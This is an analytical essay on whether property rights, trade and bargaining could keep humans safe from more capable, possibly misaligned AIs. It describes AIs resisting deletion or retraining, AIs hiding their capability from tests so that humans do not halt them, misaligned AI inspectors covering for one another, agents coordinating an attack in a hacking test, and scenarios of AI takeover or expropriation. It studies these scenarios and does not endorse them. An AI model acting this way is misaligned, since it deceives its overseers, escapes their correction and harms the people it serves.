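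Assadi used the ants in his reply to Filan. Filan responded that animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, yet humans kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals do not observe a rule against killing among themselves or towards humans, so humans have no mutual arrangement to break. Filan thought this missed the point, because Assadi's argument requires the strong to spare the weak in case someone stronger appears later, whether or not the weak would do the same for them. By that reasoning, people who expect superhuman AI should already be treating pigs better.

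Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk think about it constantly, and Filan said that most of them are not vegetarian. This evidence is informal, and these people may doubt that a future AI would take their diet into account. Still, it suggests that knowing they could be next does not automatically make people kinder to those below them.

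Assadi's better comparison is between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people by methods the man may never understand, yet it doesn't take his cart. Property can be secure despite differences in sophistication when both sides live under the same law. He contrasts this with Tasmania, where the two sides shared no law before they met.

But police and courts would stop Amazon from robbing the ice-cream seller, and the people who run them are much more like the seller than like Amazon. If AIs ran the police and the courts, humans would lose that protection unless the AIs wanted to provide it. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the danger with a city where humans live under laws that give mice most of the property and let the mice make the big decisions by running across a board. Nobody could say when the humans would take control, but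 it would be strange if they never did.

Mice are an extreme case, because they cannot understand their rights or hire anyone to defend them, while humans could do both. A child with a trust fund also depends on more capable people to protect his property, and usually keeps it. But the adults who protect him were once children, and many have children of their own.

### Has the change been gradual?

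Assadi's argument depends on AI developing slowly enough for many different AIs to become part of the economy before any of them could do without the economy. The main threat to this condition is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software and the improved AIs then do the same work faster.

He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which software progress explodes if a number, *r*, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Here *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much new research, but AIs now work four times as fast, so it takes half the time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises by only about 41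 percent with each doubling of effort, and the times lengthen from 12 months to 17 and then 24.

Estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Assadi trusts the figure from a computer chess program most, because it is based on a continuous record of changes to the program. It is the lowest of the AI estimates. He thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research, but that research also benefited from more chips and more data every year. In an explosion, progress would be too fast for factories to supply many new chips, and AIs would have to produce their own data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent.

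Assadi's other reason for expecting gradual change is that AIs are good at different things from people. He observed that the best models at the time beat almost all professional programmers in competitions but struggled to book a flight. An AI like that needs human partners for some tasks long after it has surpassed people at others.

The evidence by October 2026 fits gradual change in one respect, since several companies had systems of broadly similar ability and none had left the rest of the economy behind. But the pace was fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete in half of attempts, based on how long a skilled person would take. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every six or seven months over the whole period since 2019, though it later lowered some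 recent values.

This does not settle whether an explosion is coming, because the supply of chips was growing throughout. In May 2026 METR also warned that its tests could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. The best systems had already reached that level, so the measurements cannot show whether progress sped up further that year.

Even gradual progress would not be enough. In Assadi's account, AIs protect property because they own some, but AI systems still cannot own anything in their own names. Each year that they become more capable without becoming owners leaves less time for them to grow attached to the system. If that continues, AIs could become powerful gradually and still have no property of their own to protect.

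When Filan asked about less extreme cases, Assadi said that one AI pulling ahead slowly and 20 AIs pulling ahead quickly would both be worse than many AIs developing slowly, but better than one AI pulling ahead quickly. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These personal estimates leave out what people could lose through taxes or partial expropriation.

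### How well would AIs coordinate?

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because each may hide its strength or be unable to guarantee that it will keep its promises. Some writers think AIs could overcome these problems by reading each other's code. Assadi replies that today's AIs are neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to the AIs themselves, so reading one does not reveal whether it will keep a promise.

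He takes more seriously the idea of a treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. But one party might hide a flaw in the bot's design, and a less sophisticated party might not notice. If Anyone Builds It is more confident that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build an AI that they all trust. It counts any number of copies as a single AI if they work towards the same end, so the number of AIs matters less than the number of different goals they have.

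In August 2026 METR reported that several hundred AI agents in a hacking test had acted together to attack an outside company. This counts against the idea that AIs will struggle to act together at all. But the agents came from one company, were taking the same test and had no property to lose, so the episode does not show that AIs with different makers and conflicting goals could agree on whom to rob, divide the proceeds and trust one another afterwards.

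AIs could rob humans safely without perfect coordination if the strongest AIs could assure the weaker ones, for example with a binding promise, that they would not be robbed next. The groups with powers of 3, 4 and 5 had no way to give this assurance. If AIs became better at trusting one another, the weaker ones could therefore lose the fear on which Assadi relies.

The same ability could protect humans if they were parties to the promise. A treaty bot could guard human property as well as AI property if humans helped build it while AIs still had a reason to include them. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that humans could tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. They could ask another AI to check the design, but they would then have to know whether to trust that AI.

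## Trade and theft between humans and AI: two formal models

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, relies on humans having something to sell, unlike Assadi's argument. Salib and Goldstein first circulated the article in 2024. In November 2025, the economist Henry Thompson made a similar argument about an AI far stronger than the ones they had in mind.

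### Why both sides attack under present law

Salib and Goldstein consider misaligned AIs that can plan around what humans will do and are roughly as powerful as humans. Today the law treats an AI as its owner's property, so the company that made it may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI resisted, police and courts would side with the company. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to the company than one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so the company has a strong reason to replace the first with the second. Once replaced, the first AI could achieve none of its own goals, which gives it a strong reason to stop the company and anyone who would help the company.

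In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. AIs attack by doing whatever would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Either side would attack with full force, because a limited attack would leave the other able to strike back. An AI that killed one chief executive, for example, would soon have to fight everybody else. The table gives the AIs' payoff first.

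| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking brings the AIs 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures. That ranking rests on their judgement that striking first is a large advantage and that winning everything is worth more than living side by side without trade. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

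The model treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another, so it leaves out the divisions among AIs that Assadi relies on. In the model, any safety for humans has to come from their dealings with AIs as a single group.

### Why a promise not to harm AIs is fragile

Humans could promise not to delete AIs or change their goals, while still owning them and making them work all day. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this promise, humans either exploit AIs or ignore them, and AIs either attack or obey. The promise makes the payoff to obedient AIs 1,500 higher than it would be if humans attacked them, and lowers the humans' payoff.

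| | Humans exploit the AIs | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

AIs now do better by obeying if they expect to be exploited, and humans do better by exploiting if they expect the AIs to obey. This keeps the peace only as long as humans exploit the AIs. If humans left the AIs alone, the AIs would gain by attacking, because their payoff would be 5,000 instead of 3,000.

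The peace also depends on the exact figures. The promise has to give AIs more than 1,000, or they will attack. It also has to leave humans more than 3,000, or they will prefer to ignore the AIs, which makes attacking worthwhile. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that no promise of this kind works at 3,999, so a small drop in the value of attacking can make the promise fail.

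Even with favourable figures, the promise works only if the AIs believe it. Humans lose whatever the AIs gain from it, so they will always be tempted to take it back. The temptation grows if humans expect AIs to become stronger, because humans might win a fight today that they would lose later. Fearon found the same commitment problem between majorities and minorities in new states.

### Many small trades

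Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. A court can then enforce ordinary sales between humans and AIs. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and either party could sue if the other cheated. Salib and Goldstein do not expect a court to enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because if one side destroyed the other, the destroyed side could not sue.

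Without a court, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma. In the article's figures, buyer and seller get 1 each if they don't trade and 3 each if they do. If one takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing in return, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. A court that makes the cheat compensate the victim leaves each with 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain and getting 3.

A successful attack yields 5,000 and a trade yields only 3, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein then compare attacking with trading for as long as the relationship lasts.

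| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, which makes this an assurance game. The more trade the two sides expect, the less confident each needs to be that the other will stay peaceful in order to choose peace itself.

| Number of trades | Value to each side | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still better |
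|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 83% |

So 1,667 trades would be enough only for parties who already trusted each other almost completely. Salib and Goldstein suggest building this trust by granting AIs the rights early, while they are still too weak to attack. Humans could force such AIs to work, so choosing not to would be evidence that humans meant to keep the peace.

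The figure of 1,667 also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the traders are very patient. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. Hardly anyone is that patient from one year to the next. But if the two sides trade every day, they need only value next year's gains at about 80 percent of this year's. Peace therefore requires frequent or valuable trade, and Salib and Goldstein envisage many billions of contracts.

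Nor can the trades have a known end, or the peace would unravel, as in other games with a known last round.

Contracts would be of little use to AIs without the other two rights. An owner could confiscate whatever an AI earned, or someone could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted his terms. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, whose victims included many rich merchants of Jewish descent. It seized their assets and used them to find more victims. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they could not collect debts from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned. This supports Assadi's claim that robbing one group can damage trade for others, though the damage did not stop the Inquisition.

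### Comparative advantage and wages

Trade can protect humans only as long as they have something AIs want to buy. They could sell land and minerals, but only until AIs had bought all they wanted. After that, humans would have to sell their labor, and AIs may eventually be better at every kind of work.

Even then, both sides could gain from trade because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if he gives up less than others do by doing it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges only $300, so Alice hires her.

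An AI could be in Alice's position. Suppose it can repair 10 servers with an hour of computing time, while a person can repair only 1 in an hour. If the AI could earn $1,000 by using that computing time for something else, each repair costs it $100, so it would gain by paying a person $50 to do one. But if computing becomes cheaper, the most it will pay falls.

| What an hour of computing could earn | Most the AI will pay for an hour of human repair work |
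|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 |
| $100 | $10 |
| $20 | $2 |

A person who needs $5 an hour for food and housing cannot live on $2. He still has a comparative advantage in repairs, and if he has nothing better to do, he and the AI would both gain from a repair at $1. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but the pay may be too low to live on.

Horses had this problem when tractors arrived. They could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own shares or land and live without a wage. But if people's work is worth only $2 an hour to AIs, the prospect of losing that work would do little to deter AIs from seizing people's property.

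Following the economist Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein argue that wages could stay high if AIs were short of something that humans don't need. Humans can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI short of chips could easily spare food and electricity to pay them. But an AI short of energy would have to pay its workers with the energy it lacked. They say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors and end the shortage. It might still prefer to seize existing power stations while it waited.

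### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain the most capable AIs. An AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, and had no shortage of anything, would gain nothing by trading with them. Giving it rights would make no difference, and Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Rights would also make little difference with very weak AIs, because humans could control them anyway. Their proposal to give AIs rights is meant for those in between, a range they think is wide.

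The rights could help an AI grow out of that range, since it could use its earnings to buy chips and weapons, then attack once it no longer needed anyone. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans could attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight, and fine AIs that broke the rules. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely and the right to privacy, which they could use to hide their growing strength. They suggest, as a last resort, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since this would hurt AIs much more than humans. These measures would have to keep working as AIs got better at evading them.

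### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Humans and AIs could both prefer peace and still fail to agree on terms. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's explanation of war to this case. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, each expects 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. But suppose the AIs think they have an 80 percent chance of winning, while humans still think the chances are even. The AIs will demand at least 64 percent and the humans at least 40 percent. These demands add up to 104 percent, so no split will satisfy both.

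Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are more likely than two countries to misjudge each other's strength. Nobody has fought a war between humans and AIs, and we cannot infer from an AI's test scores how likely it is to win one. Biological weapons that kill people may not harm software. Both sides also have reason to bluff. Humans may not try to bargain if they believe AIs can never be more than obedient tools.

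Trade would make some of these mistakes less dangerous. If peaceful trade added 30, there would be 130 to divide, enough to meet the demands for 64 and 40. Trade helps less when one side is about to become much stronger. If that side were the AIs, humans would have the same reason to fight early as the minority in Fearon's account, and AIs that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

Goldstein expects such shifts in power to be large and sudden, because AIs may improve themselves and because larger models sometimes gain new abilities abruptly. Some agreements would also shift power. Humans want to be able to turn AIs off, and AIs may want to improve themselves. If either side concedes on its point, it will be weaker in the next negotiation.

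If humans and AIs did go to war, they might find it hard to limit the fighting. In the Korean War, China and the United States did not attack each other's territory. Such limits depend on focal points that both sides recognise. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare, so Goldstein doubts that they and humans could easily agree on similar limits. He suggests making the two sides more alike, for example by giving AIs territory or admitting them as citizens of democracies. But AIs could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters, which would leave humans as a minority dependent on the majority's restraint.

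### Thompson's four cases

Thompson assumes a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that humans own. He considers four cases, each meant to leave humans in a worse position than the one before.

**Credible sanctions.** Humans can still punish theft, and will do so if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 20 by tolerating the theft but only 5 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. If they would lose 50 by punishing the AI, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals.

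**Rival AIs.** The AI is now too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas. If it takes everything, some people will move their production to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI takes only part. This restraint lasts only if the AIs keep competing. In seventeenth-century Russia, large landowners lured peasants away from smaller landowners, who petitioned the tsar. A law of 1649 let landowners reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. AIs that were good at making agreements could similarly agree to stop humans from moving between them.

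**One dominant AI.** If a single AI rules everywhere, humans have nowhere to go. Thompson argues that it would tax them, like Olson's stationary bandit, because people who have lost everything produce less. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it would collect each year by taxing instead. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

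*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, δ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough, because it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. But it might expect a newer AI to replace it. If it saw a 30 percent chance of that each year, its δ would be at most 0.70, however much it cared about the future, and it would take everything.

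Thompson acknowledges that the AI might enslave humans, but thinks it would still have a selfish reason to feed them and keep them healthy. The history of slavery makes this less reassuring. On eighteenth-century Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths among enslaved people generally exceeded births, and planters bought more people from Africa to replace them. An owner who can replace workers cheaply has much less reason to look after them, and robots might one day replace humans cheaply.

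**Payment in advance.** In the last case the AI has only one opportunity to steal, so it has no interest in future taxes. Thompson suggests that humans could produce only enough to live on, which would leave little to steal, and promise to produce more if the AI paid in advance. He adapts the idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 40. The zinc arrives later, so the AI will pay only if it values a later payoff at least 80 percent (40/50) as much as an immediate one. Otherwise it ignores the humans, who remain poor.

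Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but if the AI is patient, humans get the same high payoff as when they could punish theft. That result assumes that the AI can't force people to work and that humans can withhold what it wants by not producing it. For example, humans could withhold zinc by not mining it, although the AI could then take the mine.

### Does the worst outcome need three conditions?

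Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But in all four cases, he assumes that the AI wants what humans produce. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, since a superintelligent AI would have more valuable things to do than make zinc. His argument therefore has the same weakness as Salib and Goldstein's, because even if human work is worth something to the AI, it may be worth less than the land and energy needed to keep humans alive.

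In the taxing condition, Thompson assumes that *s* is small because people who have lost everything produce little. But an AI could get rid of the humans and run their mines and power stations itself. If that brought it 40 a year, it would always gain more by taking everything than by collecting a tax of 30. At a δ of 0.9, taxing would be worth 300 and taking everything 460. At 0.99, the values would be 3,000 and 4,060, so a more patient AI would have more reason to replace humans.

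Rival AIs would not protect humans either if none of them wanted human output. No AI would pay in advance for something it could produce more cheaply itself. Punishment could still deter theft, because it doesn't depend on humans being productive. But if humans could not punish the AI, even a perfectly patient AI might take everything.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, but might harm them while pursuing its own goals, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wanted nothing they had.

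### Would an independent AI have less reason to attack?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, where Assadi works, argues that an AI that does not need humans also has less reason to attack them. This is plausible if humans own only a small part of a much larger economy. If humans owned 1 percent of all wealth, an attack that destroyed more than 1 percent of the total would leave the AIs worse off, and even a minor war could do that much damage.

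But the stronger AIs became, the less damage they might suffer in a war. If they could defeat humans while destroying only 0.1 percent of all wealth, taking the humans' 1 percent would be well worth it. Barnett's argument therefore holds only if attacking humans continues to cost more than their property is worth.

An AI could also have no use for humans but still want their land and energy. British settlers in Tasmania did not need to trade with Aboriginal people, but they wanted the grasslands. Humans depend on much more than they own. They need farmland, clean air and a tolerable climate, so an AI that wanted them to survive could not cover the land with solar panels or let waste heat from its factories warm the planet too much. Sparing humans might therefore require the AI to give up far more than the 1 percent they own.

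The AI would give up much less by leaving humans their land and energy if it could build in space, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But it would first need mines, factories and power stations on Earth to get there. Humans would be in most danger after AIs had stopped needing their work but before AIs could easily get land and energy elsewhere.

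## Bargaining when the stronger side no longer needs the weaker

In the discussion under Barnett's 2024 post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a critic objected that a peaceful deal between humans and much stronger AIs might amount to extortion. The AIs could demand nearly everything humans own in return for not attacking, and humans would still do better to hand it over than to fight. Barnett answered that even then, humans would be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would add so much to the economy.

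Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both partners do better than they would without each other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that trade cannot keep the relationship between humans and AI mutualistic once AI no longer needs humans. The result applies to the model, and nobody has yet observed humans bargaining with an AI far stronger than themselves.

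### A peaceful bargain can still be a loss

A party will refuse any deal that gives it less than its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. The disagreement point may be much less than what the party had before it met the other.

Suppose a village produces 60 a year until a stronger group settles next to it. If the two cannot agree, the newcomers will take most of the village's fields. If they cooperate, they will produce 100 between them, which is 30 more than they would have after a breakdown, and they split that gain equally. (The figures are invented.)

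| Situation | Village | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Before they met | 60 | |
| Bargaining fails | 20 | 50 |
| They agree | 35 | 65 |

The agreement is peaceful and wastes nothing. It gives each side 15 more than a breakdown would, but the village is still 25 worse off than before the newcomers came. Athens offered Melos this kind of bargain when it proposed that the Melians keep their land and pay tribute.

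Fearon and Goldstein compare peace with war, and by that standard the village has done well, whereas Mohseni compares peace with the world before AI. Barnett's critic gave an extreme example of the difference, in which AIs are so strong that they offer humans a painless death in return for not resisting. Both sides would prefer this deal to a violent struggle that also ended with the humans dead.

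A breakdown could also happen without war. Humans could lose much of what they have if AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials.

### When trade can protect humans

In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Most of the results depend on five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ (capability) | How much of its own goal the AI achieves with one unit of resources |
| θ (independence) | The fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help, from 0 to 1 |
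| γ | The fraction of the AI's full output that it would lose if bargaining with humans failed |
| *x*ₕ | The share of resources humans need to be as well off as before AI |
| α (alignment) | The weight the AI puts on human welfare instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1 |

Humans need a smaller share of resources as AI makes those resources more productive for them. If AI makes resources five times as productive for humans, they need only a fifth as much, so *x*ₕ is 0.2. The model also includes a minimum share that keeps human workers and institutions going, which in this example is assumed to be no more than 0.2.

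Now suppose the AI cares nothing for humans and they cannot hurt it, so α and γ are both zero. If it gives humans a share *x*, it works at full productivity with the rest and gets κ(1 − *x*). If it gives them nothing, it has all the resources but gets only κθ. It therefore gains from the deal only if

κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, or *x* < 1 − θ.

Humans gain only if *x* is greater than *x*ₕ. A share that benefits both sides exists only if θ is less than 1 − *x*ₕ, which is 0.8 in this example. The table shows what the AI gets when κ is 100.

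| Independence θ | AI's output without humans | AI's output after giving humans 0.2 | Can a deal benefit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | No |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | No |

If κ were 1,000, every output in the table would be ten times as large, but the answers would be the same. Greater capability therefore does not end the protection unless it also makes the AI more independent. Mohseni expects that it will, but this is an assumption of the argument. He recommends monitoring how much AI still depends on human labour, chips and power.

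Comparative advantage means that humans add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1. But the condition is still that they add more than the 20 percent of resources they need.

Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Suppose the AI depends on them completely but has nearly all the bargaining power, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave humans with half their former welfare. The AI then has to offer them only slightly more than that. In the model, a share of about 8 percent is enough, well below the 20 percent they would need to be as well off as before.

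Mohseni tried about 16,000 combinations of assumptions. Even if the AI did not care about humans at all, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but the parties reached such a deal in only 37 percent. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not forecasts. In his main illustration, where the AI's bargaining power grows along with its independence, trade stops protecting humans when θ is only about a third, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches two-thirds.

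### The power to impose costs

Humans also have leverage if they can hurt the AI (γ above zero). The AI will then accept a deal that restores humans to their old position only if (1 − θ) + γ is greater than *x*ₕ. For a fully independent AI, 1 − θ is zero, so γ alone has to exceed 0.2.

Suppose humans could destroy 30 units of the AI's output. If the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.3 and the threat is large enough. If it can produce 1,000, the same damage makes γ only 0.03. Mohseni assumes that the damage humans can do will not keep pace with what AI can produce. That seems likely for strikes and lawsuits but is less obvious for sabotage, since a more productive economy may also lose more when a single power grid fails.

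Mohseni does not count a relationship held together only by threats as a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist. The AI would also have a reason to disarm them, which is the danger Hobbes saw in the power to hurt. Mohseni sets γ to zero from this point on.

### How much would the AI have to care?

Once θ is 1 and γ is 0, humans are in the position of Hume's weak creatures, and only the AI's concern for them can leave them as well off as before. The model shows how strong that concern has to be. By letting humans have *x*ₕ, the AI gives up κ*x*ₕ of its own goal, which it weights by 1 − α. In return it gets human welfare at the pre-AI level, about 0.63 in the model's units, which it weights by α. It benefits only if 0.63α is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ, so α has to exceed

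κ*x*ₕ/(κ*x*ₕ + 0.63).

This lower bound holds however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power has to care about human welfare more than the lower bound, because it stops giving once it values keeping the next bit of resources more than the gain in human welfare from giving it away. That gain shrinks as humans get richer.

| Capability κ | Lower bound on α | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
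|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The value of α depends on the units in which we measure the AI's goal and human welfare, so only the direction of change is meaningful. An α of 0.97, for example, does not mean that an AI is 97 percent safe.

That direction depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value humans place on it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible fits the premise, while one that wants to keep a single museum in good order does not. When Mohseni reran his combinations with goals whose value does not grow with capability, none required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with 42 percent before. Neither the exchange condition nor the finding that bargaining power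 can leave humans worse off depends on the premise.

Yudkowsky defends something like the premise in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He argues that a company that built an AI content with a small solar panel in the woods would count it as a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect companies to favour persistent AIs, but a weaker reason to expect goals that no amount of resources could satisfy, since a very persistent worker can still have a limited task.

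A satisfied AI might not be safe either if humans want to keep the ability to correct it. The more effective their oversight is, the more the AI must care about humans to accept it. Suppose control makes up 20 percent of what humans value, and full control would give them a 30 percent chance of overriding an AI that is otherwise achieving its whole goal. The AI will accept this only if α is at least 0.6. If the chance of an override is 60 percent, α must be at least 0.75.

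### Before the AI becomes independent

Humans could try to stop AI development while they still have leverage. This is another case of Fearon's commitment problem. Even if a more advanced AI could make both sides richer, humans will halt development if they expect to have less than they do now once the AI is independent. Both sides then lose the extra wealth. Mohseni advises making binding promises early, because later ones will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

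Humans can halt wastefully more often when an AI cares about them moderately. In one of Mohseni's examples, they do so in 65 percent of the cases he tried when the AI's care for humans (α) is zero, and in 86 percent when it is 0.8. The caring AI has already given them a better deal, so they have more to lose by going on. The problem disappears only when α is nearly 1.

Humans also need to know when to halt, and a capable AI may have reason to hide its ability. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, hiding lowers its payoff by 2, and tests detect hiding 30 percent of the time. A 70 percent chance of 10 is worth 7, and subtracting the 2 leaves an expected gain of 5 from hiding. An AI that cares about humans has the same motive, since it cannot help them after they shut it down. Humans then cannot tell from the tests which AIs are capable or which are misaligned.

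This result assumes that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such AIs are rare enough that humans would let a low-scoring AI continue. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt an AI should not depend on its capability alone.

### Suppliers who undercut one another

The discussion so far has treated humans as a single bargaining party. If they compete with each other instead, they can lose their leverage even while the AI still depends on what they sell.

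Suppose an AI needs a material worth 100 to it, and either of two countries can supply all of it. Each country had 40 before AI and will have 25 if the AI buys from the other. If one asks for 60, the other can win the contract by asking for 59, and the bidding continues down to 25. The AI gets the material for a quarter of its value, and both countries are worse off than before AI. If they sold the material jointly, they could hold out for more, as medieval merchants could by trading through a guild.

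Workers are in the same position as the two countries if an AI needs a million people but can choose among billions. Control of something scarce, such as the production of advanced chips, may therefore protect only those who control it. In Mohseni's example, an elite of 5 percent stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them. For everyone else to stay better off when θ is 0.5, the AI's care for them, α, must be 0.81. This gap comes from his assumptions that other people have less bargaining power and would lose more in a breakdown. If they had the same bargaining power and breakdown losses as the elite, they would need no care from the AI when θ is 0.5.

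Competition among AIs helps humans for a while. If several AIs bid for human work, the human share could rise as high as 1 − θ. This is half of all resources when θ is 0.5, but only 5 percent when θ is 0.95, however many AIs are bidding.

### Why caring AIs may lose ground

An AI that shares its resources with humans has less left to invest than one that keeps everything. If AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, selfish AIs will gradually displace those that share unless someone penalises the selfish ones. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it.

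Suppose aligned AIs leave 20 percent of their resources to humans, and inspectors confiscate half the resources of any misaligned AI they catch. If inspectors catch 30 percent of the misaligned AIs, that group loses 15 percent of its resources on average. It keeps 85 percent, while aligned AIs keep 80 percent, so misaligned AIs spread. If inspectors catch 80 percent, the group loses 40 percent on average, which leaves it with 60 percent, and misaligned AIs die out.

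The danger is greater if the inspectors are AIs drawn from the same population, because misaligned inspectors do not report other misaligned AIs. In the second case, misaligned AIs would then die out if they started as less than half of the population but take over if they started as more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing inspectors from outside the population they inspect.

One generous AI is not enough to protect the human share. If several AIs care about humans, each benefits when another supports humans, so each prefers to leave that to the others. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to *x*ₕ or lower.

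Selfish AIs may take a long time to overtake generous ones. Suppose AIs that keep everything grow by 10 percent a year and those that give away a fifth grow by 8 percent. If the selfish ones start with 1 percent of the resources, they need about 250 years to catch up. Developers can replace a model much faster than that. For the next few decades, what companies choose to build and retire probably matters more than this difference in growth, though those choices could also favour AIs that keep more for their users and share less with everyone else.

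### Objections and replies

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside their hosts for more than a billion years. Mohseni replies that the hosts still need them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Domesticated animals often survive because people control their breeding, which is not the future that optimists about AI have in mind for humans.

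Others argue that a very rich AI economy could keep humans using a tiny share of its resources, since the Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and that Arnault doesn't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Mohseni makes the same point with the model. If θ is 1 and γ is 0, an AI that doesn't care about humans loses something on every unit it leaves them, however rich it is.

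He concedes that growth can reduce how much the AI needs to care. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while resources become ten times as productive in human hands, *x*ₕ falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the lower bound on α stays at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.97. He doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy whatever the technology.

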